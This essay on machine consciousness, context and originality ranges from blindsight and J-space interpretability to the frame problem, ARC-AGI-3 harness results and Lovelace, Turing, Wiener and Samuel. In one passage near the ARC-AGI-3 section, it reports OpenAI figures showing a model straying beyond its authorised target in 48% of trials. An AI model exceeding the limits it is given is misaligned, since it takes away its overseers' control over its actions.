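People with damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, go blind in the part of their visual field that the damaged tissue served. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of this area in an operation. They flashed lights in his blind field and asked him to point to where he thought they had been. He pointed fairly accurately, and he could also guess whether a line was vertical or horizontal. D.B. insisted that he saw nothing and was only guessing, and was astonished when the researchers showed him a film of the tests. Weiskrantz called the ability blindsight.

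Another patient, G.Y., lost most of the right half of his vision after a childhood accident. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey ran 200 trials in which he judged whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind field. He was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After each answer he bet high or low on being right. Someone who can tell when he has seen something should bet high on those answers, but G.Y. bet high on only about half of his correct answers. He gave up a good deal of money, although his answers showed that his brain had the information he needed.

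Critics doubt that such patients are wholly unaware. Some patients report a vague feeling that something has happened, especially when the stimulus moves quickly. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues let a patient rate how clearly she had seen each stimulus on a four-point scale, instead of saying yes or no. Her accuracy rose with her ratings, which suggests weak conscious vision. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight in general is degraded conscious vision in people who are cautious about saying they saw something. Caution could also explain G.Y.'s betting, since a person who dislikes losing may bet low even when he is fairly confident.

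Paul Azzopardi and Cowey had tested one form of this explanation in 1997. They asked G.Y. either to say whether a stimulus was present or to choose which of two intervals contained it. After they corrected for his caution, he was still more sensitive when choosing between intervals. Sighted people looking at very faint stimuli were equally sensitive in both tasks. This is good evidence that G.Y.'s vision differs from ordinary faint vision, though it doesn't prove that he experiences nothing.

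If the usual interpretation of blindsight is right, a person can distinguish objects and act on the difference without being aware of them. But blindsight is much less useful than sight. Patients rarely use the information unless someone prompts them to guess, so a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. In 2008 Persaud and Cowey asked G.Y. to name the position where a pattern had *not* appeared. He could do this with his normal vision, but in his blind field he tended to name the position where the pattern had appeared. The information influenced his answer, but he couldn't use it to rule out that position.

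G.Y. seems to lack both experience of the pattern and access to information about it, so his case doesn't show which of the two flexible thinking requires, although a defender of the argument could take it as proof that experience is required. Block separated the two by imagining a "superblindsighter", who has trained himself to guess without prompting and finds himself knowing that there is an X on his left. This person could use the information as freely as anyone else, although he would have no visual experience of the X. Nobody has found a real patient like this, but a machine that had access consciousness without experience would resemble the superblindsighter.

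### Judging machines by theories of consciousness

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so a model's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it does. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed instead to examine how AI systems work. They derived 14 indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems for each one. A system with more of the indicators would be a better candidate for consciousness. They found no strong candidate but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Butlin, Long and 18 others restated the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026).

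Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for a system with a global workspace:

- It has specialised modules that work in parallel.
- The modules connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so that information has to compete for entry.
- Every module receives whatever is in the workspace.
- What enters the workspace depends on what is already there, which allows the system to work through a complex task.

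The indicator method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Another weakness, which Butlin and colleagues point out, is that researchers developed the underlying theories mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. Such comparisons reveal only what differs between the two states. If consciousness requires a living body, for example, the experiments would not have shown it, because every participant had one.

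The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may well require life. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. A computer program can run on different machines, but Seth argues that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from its physical material, because a neuron's activity is tied to its chemistry and to keeping itself alive. He also thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that experience grows out of this task. Just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulation of a brain might not produce any experience.

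Seth's case is suggestive but not conclusive. Simulating a storm produces no rain, whereas simulating a calculation actually performs it, and we don't know which of these consciousness resembles. His case also gives little support to those who deny machine intelligence. He warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness must go together just because they do in human beings, and he expects that AI could become much more capable without becoming conscious.

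Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, separates intelligence and consciousness even more sharply. Its measure of consciousness, Φ (phi), is roughly how much more a system constrains its own past and future states as a whole than its parts would if they were independent. Φ depends on the hardware, not the program. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi, Christof Koch and others applied the theory to a very small network and to a simple computer that simulated it exactly. By their calculation, the network formed a single integrated whole, while the computer divided into many small ones. They concluded that a computer could reproduce everything a person does and still have no experience like a person's.

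If the theory is right, ordinary computers are not conscious in anything like the way people are, but this doesn't make them less intelligent. Many researchers find some of the theory's other consequences hard to accept. Scott Aaronson calculated that a large grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted the result. Adrien Doerig and colleagues showed in 2019 that any network with feedback loops has an equivalent without them that behaves the same way. The theory assigns no consciousness to the network without loops, so no behavioural test could show that the theory is right.

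Global workspace theory also has problems. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both this theory and integrated information theory, published results from 256 people who had looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity. The recordings did not show the lasting synchrony within the visual areas that integrated information theory had predicted. They also mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory had predicted when an image disappeared. Given these problems, a verdict on machines that depends on any one theory can only be tentative.

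### A workspace inside a language model

Until recently, most work on these questions considered only the general design of AI systems. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside several Claude models for something that does the job of a workspace.

A language model calculates in layers, and at each layer it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. For every token in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction that, on average over 1,000 texts, made the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation. The lens identifies concepts that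 the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. They call this part of the model's representations the J-space, and it accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the contents of the J-space. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions put to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same replacement could also affect different tasks. When "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. The model was clearly responding to more than the words on the page, though Searle could still call this shuffling symbols.

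Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage in which the researchers had replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model labelled the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues compare one of their results to blindsight. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of each line's length. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and tampering with numbers there did not affect where it broke the lines. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model had already been using the line length, but it needed the J-space to report it.

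The model can also fail to avoid an answer, as G.Y. did. In a test described by Dehaene and Naccache, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and then had to name either the country these suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country.

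Removing the ten most active concepts at each point had a broader effect. The model could still judge whether a review was favourable and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the most severe version of the test its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page.

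These experiments bear on the first horn of the dilemma. If the job of consciousness is to make information available for report and flexible reasoning, these models do at least part of it. Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced some of the findings on a model that Anthropic didn't make, according to the introduction to the *External commentary*.

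Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations have this special status, but they are less sure that these form a workspace. The lens selects directions that strongly influence later output, so it is not very surprising that they influence many parts of the model. Different concepts might also become available through separate mechanisms rather than a common workspace. Nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of specialised modules for a workspace to connect. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body, keeps no lasting memory of a conversation and has little activity of its own when it isn't processing text.

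Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once science has explained access in enough detail. They suspect that people who insist on something more are assuming a special ingredient that only brains have. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found so far. But they remain highly uncertain about experience, because a workspace might produce it only under conditions that every human brain meets and a computer does not.

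Gurnee and colleagues asked the models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and the models normally responded in the language of thoughts and feelings. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space, the models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a flat and mechanical style. The same intervention also flattened their descriptions of other people, such as someone opening a letter from a friend after years of silence. The J-space evidently helps a model to write vividly about experience, whoever the experience belongs to. The experiment doesn't show that the researchers switched off an inner life, because vivid writing about an experience doesn't require anyone to be having it, as novelists show when they write about invented characters.

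## Context: whether a machine can take it into account

If premise 5 is true and machines cannot take context into account, we would expect them to misread some sentences and bungle some tasks because they overlook something any sensible person would consider.

In a 1960 report on machine translation, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a classic example. A boy named John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose. English readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, though the sizes aren't given in the story. Bar-Hillel thought no program, existing or imaginable, could make this choice, because it would need something like a universal encyclopedia, an idea he dismissed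 as fantasy.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave another example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. If all the demonstrators were women, a French translator would have to know which group "they" refers to in order to choose between *ils* and *elles*.

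Context also determines what someone should do. If a manager tells a cleaner to throw away everything on a desk, the cleaner will not throw away the laptop.

### From no consciousness to no context

The reasoning behind premise 5 has to be assembled from several authors. The argument is that understanding a remark means working out what the speaker intends, and that only a conscious being with a will can have intentions or recognise them in others. On this view, a machine has neither consciousness nor a will, so it cannot work out what anyone means.

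Landgrebe and Smith come closest to saying all of this. They hold that people mean things by their sentences because they have intentions, and that a written sentence keeps only a trace of those intentions in the way its symbols fit together. In their view, a language model fits an equation to such traces, and only a human reader can recover the meaning. They say the same about pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation and the rest of the conversation. They accept that a model's answers can be very convincing when the question resembles its training text, but otherwise expect it to make things up, including "entire valleys in Switzerland".

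But a trace may be enough for many purposes. Ordinary writing contains much information about the sizes of boxes and pens, and no theorem prevents a model from using it to read "pen" as "playpen". Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the model would still not understand the sentence. That may be true, but their point would then no longer be about whether a machine can take context into account when it translates.

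### The frame problem and Dreyfus

A machine with Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia would still have to find the right facts in it. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a narrow version of this difficulty, which they named the frame problem. Suppose a robot reasons by formal logic and knows that a block is red and on the table. It also knows that moving the block to the shelf puts it on the shelf. These statements don't imply that the block is still red afterwards. The programmer could add a statement that moving a block doesn't change its colour, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts might require nearly 100,000 such statements. Logicians later found ways to avoid writing so many. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write roughly one rule per fact, saying that the fact stays true unless one of the listed actions changes it.

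Philosophers took over the name for the broader question of how anything can find the facts that matter without first examining all those that don't. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has begun a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb goes off. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant effects, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore.

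The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had raised the broader problem in the 1960s. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) credits him with formulating the frame problem in 1965, though McCarthy and Hayes named it and formulated the narrow version. One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on horses. A programmer can tell the machine to consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But on a particular day it may matter more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The programmer can add rules about allergies and quarrels, but the machine then needs further rules for when those apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as important before they apply any rule.

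This was a good argument against the AI of his time, which relied on explicit rules. It applies less clearly to a trained neural network, which doesn't look up a rule to decide what is important. Dreyfus later took such networks seriously but doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared enough of their needs and bodily experience. Language models have no bodily experience, though they learn a lot about human needs from what people write.

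### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's book applies a version of their modelling argument to context. They list seven properties, any one of which makes a system complex, and say that human intelligence has all seven. Two of these are dependence on context and being non-ergodic, which means roughly that no amount of past observation reveals how the system will behave in future. Past throws of a die show roughly how often each number will come up in future, but ten years of teenage slang are a poor guide to what "sick" will mean a decade later. They argue that conversation is also non-ergodic. Each remark changes what the next can mean, and after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine.

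The number of possible conversations doesn't prove much by itself. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and children learn to add any of them after practising on a tiny fraction. Learning from a small sample depends on whether the examples share regularities that carry over to new cases. Conversations must share some, because otherwise strangers could not understand each other.

The point about change is stronger. A model that finished training last year has not learned this year's slang, but it can often pick up a new word from the prompt. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3, an early language model, that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote a sentence that began "we screeghed at each other for several minutes".

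Engineers built language models without first having a predictive mathematical model of language, which they need according to the modelling argument. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call the result of training "implicit" mathematics, because its equations come from feeding data into a machine rather than from a mathematician's thinking. Researchers have to test such equations to find out whether they still work in unfamiliar situations.

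### Relevance and living things

Roli and colleagues base their argument on life instead of consciousness. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for whatever an agent's surroundings allow it to do or prevent it from doing. A brick, for example, can be part of a wall, hold a door open, keep a tarpaulin from blowing away or crack a coconut. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them, and that this rules out AGI on any computer, even one with a robot body.

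They illustrate the kind of flexibility they mean with a riddle that lists rows of digits and gives a number as the answer for each row. Algebra gives no simple solution, because the answer is the number of closed loops in the shapes of the digits. An 8 has two loops and a 6 has one, so 86 gives 3. To solve the riddle, one has to stop seeing the digits as numbers. A program can easily count the loops, so the difficulty is in thinking to count them.

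Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop the argument further. "Relevance realization" is their term for picking out what matters from everything that might. They say that organisms live in a "large world", where problems arrive vague and new kinds of thing keep turning up, while an algorithm lives in a "small world", whose possible contents its programmers have fixed, directly or indirectly. They give three main reasons why no algorithm can fully capture relevance:

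- Nobody can write down the set of features that might be relevant, and relevant features have no property in common by which a program could recognise them.
- A program that searches for the relevant features needs a set of candidates to search. Choosing the candidates is another search, which needs its own set of candidates, and so on.
- Relevance depends on goals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. A machine's goals come from outside, so nothing matters to the machine itself.

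Their simplest example is a bacterium that meets food and poison in the same place and has to approach or retreat. It has no nervous system, and they insist that it needs no awareness or explicit intention. Roli and colleagues likewise say that "choice", as they use the word, does not imply consciousness. If they are right, bacteria can do something that computers cannot, but consciousness isn't the reason. Their work supports the conclusion that machines cannot take context into account, but undermines the argument that this is because machines lack consciousness.

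Jaeger argued in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living systems, unlike algorithms, set their own goals. He still regards the ability to judge what is relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI, according to the notes for his interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

### Whether a machine can learn what nobody can list

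An algorithm can sometimes deal with things that nobody can list in advance. For example, nobody can list all the prime numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a short program can test whether any given number is prime.

Roli and colleagues could reply that the uses of a brick, unlike primes, have no exact definition. But nobody has an exact definition of what all handwritten 7s have in common either, and people write new ones every day. Neural networks learned to read handwritten digits from examples, without a complete list or a definition, and have been reading them on cheques since the 1990s.

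Some problems are beyond every algorithm. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A proof like that needs a precise statement of the problem, and Jaeger and colleagues hold that nobody can state the problem of relevance precisely. Instead of a proof, they offer an analogy with Gödel's work, asking whether it is surprising that the world resists complete formalisation when mathematics does.

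A robot's movements are also easier to list than the uses of a brick. If a robot arm has six joints, each with 100 possible positions, it has 10¹² possible poses and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of ten poses. Those sequences are far too many to try, but they are finite in number and include everything the arm can do with a brick in ten poses. Nobody can list the purposes those movements might serve, however. The argument about affordances therefore depends on the claim that only living things have goals of their own.

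The regress in the second reason would apply to organisms too if they had to search for candidates before searching for what is relevant. A bacterium avoids it because evolution has given it receptors that respond to some molecules and not to others, so it doesn't have to choose what to react to. Training does something similar for a neural network by setting parameters that make some parts of the input count for more than others. Jaeger and colleagues would rightly say that the network's goal came from its makers, but a goal can make things relevant wherever it came from. If a robot vacuum cleaner is programmed to keep its battery charged, the charging dock is relevant to it and the colour of the curtains isn't. The bacterium, unlike the vacuum cleaner, will die if it fails, and this may be why its goals matter to it. Showing that this difference makes the vacuum cleaner worse at finding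 its dock would take a further argument.

Jaeger and colleagues concede that an algorithm can "superficially *mimic*" relevance realization. They claim only that it will never capture the whole process, because every formal description leaves out some meaning. But they say this is true for any limited being, including people. Experiments would be needed to find out whether machines overlook more than people do.

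Other researchers treat relevance as something a machine might compute. In *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*, Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018) apply a mathematical theory of perception and action to both affordances and the frame problem. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would handle objects to learn which actions produce which sensations, and apply that knowledge to find new uses for the objects. Both are proposals, and neither shows whether a robot could match human improvisation.

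### Context without awareness

If people need consciousness to take context into account, they should be unable to do so for things they don't consciously see. Psychologists have tested this by showing people with normal vision pictures in ways that keep them from consciously seeing them.

Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011) used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a rapidly changing pattern of bright shapes while the other sees a still photograph. The pattern dominates, so the viewer may not see the photograph for several seconds. Photographs containing an object that didn't belong in the scene became visible sooner than normal ones, which suggested that the brain had detected the mismatch while the picture was still invisible. Mudrik and colleagues concluded that fitting an object to its background doesn't require awareness, though dealing with something novel might. The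 Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Psychologists Discover We've Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*, presented this as a challenge to the common view that integration requires awareness.

One worry was that the odd photographs were simply easier to see, for example because they had stronger contrasts. Pieter Moors and colleagues tested this in *Scene Integration Without Awareness* (2016) by showing some of the pictures upside down, which makes a scene harder to interpret but leaves its contrasts the same. In three experiments, they found no convincing evidence that odd scenes appeared sooner, either upright or upside down.

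A failure to find an effect may only mean that an experiment was too small, so Moors and colleagues also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect. The measure is the Bayes factor:

B = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

When B is 6, the results are six times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. A value near 1 means the experiment gives little evidence either way.

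A second finding seemed sound until 2018. In *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, Mudrik and Koch (2013) flashed scenes, such as a man pouring coffee into a mug or into a roll of toilet paper, and masked them with other images so that people didn't see them. People then judged as fast as possible whether a second, visible scene was normal or odd, and they were slower after an invisible odd scene. In 2018 Mudrik, who had helped to produce both original findings, tried with Dan Biderman to reproduce this one. They could not, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect.

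They did find that odd scenes slowed down people who saw them briefly but noticed nothing wrong. So people can register that an object is out of place without realising it, provided they are aware of the picture.

Later results are mixed. Biderman and colleagues (2020) used a figure that can be read as either "B" or "13". They found that invisible context influenced whether people took it for a letter or a number, but found no such influence from whole words. Tal, Sar-Shalom and colleagues (2024) concluded, in the words of their title, that "awareness is needed for contextual effects in ambiguous object recognition". Together, these results fit the view of Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014) that integration doesn't always require consciousness, but is more likely to when the material is complex or new.

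If the 2011 experiment had held up, it would have shown that even human brains can fit an object to its context without awareness, and the link between consciousness and context would have looked very weak. Because the replications failed, the link remains possible but unproven. Hiding a picture also weakens the brain's response to it. For *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes* (2019), researchers scanned people's brains as they viewed similar scenes. Normal and odd scenes produced different activity in several areas when people could see them, but the researchers detected no difference when the scenes were masked. They cautioned that masking may have reduced the activity below what their method could detect. So people may fail to use hidden context because their brains process too little of the picture, rather than because they aren't conscious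 of it.

Even if human brains need awareness to take context into account, a machine might not. One can test whether a machine can tell that the coffee is going into the wrong object by showing it the photograph and asking.

### How a language model uses context

A language model has two sources of context. Its parameters contain what it learned from its training text, such as the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. The prompt describes the particular situation. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017, combines the two.

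Each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, so "pen" starts out with its senses mixed together. From the list for each token the model calculates three more: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score, sᵢⱼ, for how much j should influence i. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

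It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and uses the sum to update token i. Suppose that, when the model updates "pen", the score is 2 for "box", 1 for "in" and 0 for "John", and ignore the other words. The weights are then about 67%, 24% and 9%, so most of the new information comes from "box", which can shift the representation of "pen" towards the meaning "enclosure". A real model does this many times in parallel and repeats it through dozens of layers. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

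Most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. When such a model reaches "they" in Winograd's sentence, it has not yet processed "feared" or "advocated", so it has to work out who "they" are while processing later words, as a human reader does.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences like Winograd's to test machines for common sense. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, so he hoped simple word statistics would not help. At the first contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% of the pronouns right, not far above guessing, while people usually score over 90%. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar sentences had reached about 90% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, some of whom had helped run the challenge, later declared it defeated.

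They did not think this meant machines had acquired common sense. In about one in seven of the sentences, word association is enough to suggest the answer, a flaw Levesque and his colleagues had warned against. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar just because racecars are known for going fast. The best-known examples had also been on the internet for years. Still, Bar-Hillel had said that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and he made no exception for programs that use statistics.

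### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

A Winograd sentence presents everything in a single line, but a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by taking turns and seeing what changes. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that language models fail on inputs unlike their training text, the models should do badly on these games, and at first they did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

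OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People can solve all the games, but the scoring penalises unnecessary moves.

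In September 2026 the foundation tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways on games it had not made public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with OpenAI's methods Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

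Some of the ability to handle context came from the engineering around the model. As far as ARC Prize and OpenAI describe it, though, that engineering preserved what the model had already worked out and did not supply knowledge of the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move, and had only her own brief notes to go by, would also do worse. Better memory was not enough on its own, since Sol reached only 38.3% with both settings changed. That score was on the public games, so it is not strictly comparable with Astra's. On the standard harness, where the scores are comparable, Astra reached 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

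Other harnesses produce equally large gains. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. A harness can provide a method for exploring or planning as well as memory, so these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what each harness does.

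The division matters little to what machines can do, because the harness is also software and the claim that no computation can take context into account covers the whole system. It matters more when assigning credit, since OpenAI's engineers decided what the system would remember and how. But they did not decide which features of a particular game were important.

Astra's notes show how it made those decisions. In one game it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it started one maze game with a program to find its way. It then wrote another to deal with guards, and a third when it found that some of them patrolled. The model changed its own description of the problem as it learned more about the game, whereas Jaeger and colleagues say that an algorithm always works within a frame that someone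 else has given it.

They could fairly reply that a video game is still a small world. ARC Prize itself says that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but the human players were members of the public who had never seen the games.

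Machines still mishandle context in other ways. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A model can also go beyond what its users want. For Astra's launch, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would stray outside the limits set for it. Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures from a single test, so they do not show that Astra will respect such limits elsewhere.

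It is also unclear how Sol failed. It may have missed that the limits applied, or it may have registered them and carried on regardless, like a driver who understands a "no entry" sign and drives in anyway.

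## Originality: whether anything comes out that was not put in

Premise 5 also includes the claim that machines cannot originate anything, which is much older than the claim about context. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In a note she added to the translation, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

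Lovelace still expected a great deal from the engine. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could state the relations between notes in a form it could work on. Her notes also set out, step by step, how it would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics. The engine could have continued the sequence past any number she had worked out, but people had to supply the method.

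### Turing's replies

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought the evidence she had made her view reasonable but did not cover every possible machine.

He also considered a weaker version of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people found the claim plausible because they assumed that a mind that knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. On that assumption, anyone who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win.

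Amigo is right that "surprise is not origination". Surprise is a poor test of originality, since a coin can surprise the person who tosses it.

Turing had two better replies. First, he asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by his teachers, or the result of following well-known principles. Second, he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, so that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea from outside sets off only a brief response in them. In a few people's minds, one idea can set off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be like that too, but did not claim to have shown that it could.

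In a 1951 BBC talk, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it, rather than that the result was implicit in the program and all the originality was ours. He was proposing a way to assign credit, and someone could reject it without being mistaken about what the machine did.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

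Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the question had practical consequences. The standfirst of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". One of his examples, quoted in the online post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, is a machine that plays a war game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and ruin the country.

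Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply. A machine has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he argued, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Samuel's contrast between people and machines therefore depends on free will, as Amigo's does.

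It was a surprising reply from Samuel, because his own checkers program was some of the best evidence for Wiener. The program, which he described in 1959, looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measured a feature of the position, such as control of the centre, and each w was a weight that set how much the feature counted. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent, which gave the program a fixed measure of progress. He did not specify the weights of the other features, or even whether each feature was good or bad.

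The program learned the weights by playing. It compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the second score was higher, it had undervalued the position, so it adjusted the weights to reduce the error. It also replaced features that were of little use with others from the list. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, but lost the rematch.

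In the ordinary sense, Samuel did not put the weights in, because he didn't know what they were; if he had, he could have played as well as the program did. In another sense they were there from the start, because they followed from his program and the games it played. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, used "put in" in much this second sense when he called a computer's conclusions "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". But Euclid's theorems are also logical consequences of his axioms.

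Samuel's argument about purposes was stronger. He decided that the program should play checkers and try to win, and he wrote its list of features. The program could not add features of its own, which he regarded as a shortcoming. Modern neural networks such as AlphaZero learn their own features, so this limit no longer applies to machines in general, although developers still choose what to reward.

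The two men were mostly arguing about different things. Wiener claimed that a machine could find strategies its makers had not foreseen, while Samuel's claim was about whose intentions the machine was carrying out. Both claims can be true, and Samuel's offers little reassurance to anyone worried about Wiener's, since a disastrous strategy is just as dangerous when it comes from the programmer's own goal. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel still called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an "obsession". But he also wrote that computers were doing, or would soon do, many tasks that people had thought only people could do.

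### Criteria of originality

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, so a girl who works out Pythagoras's theorem without having heard of it is creative in this sense.

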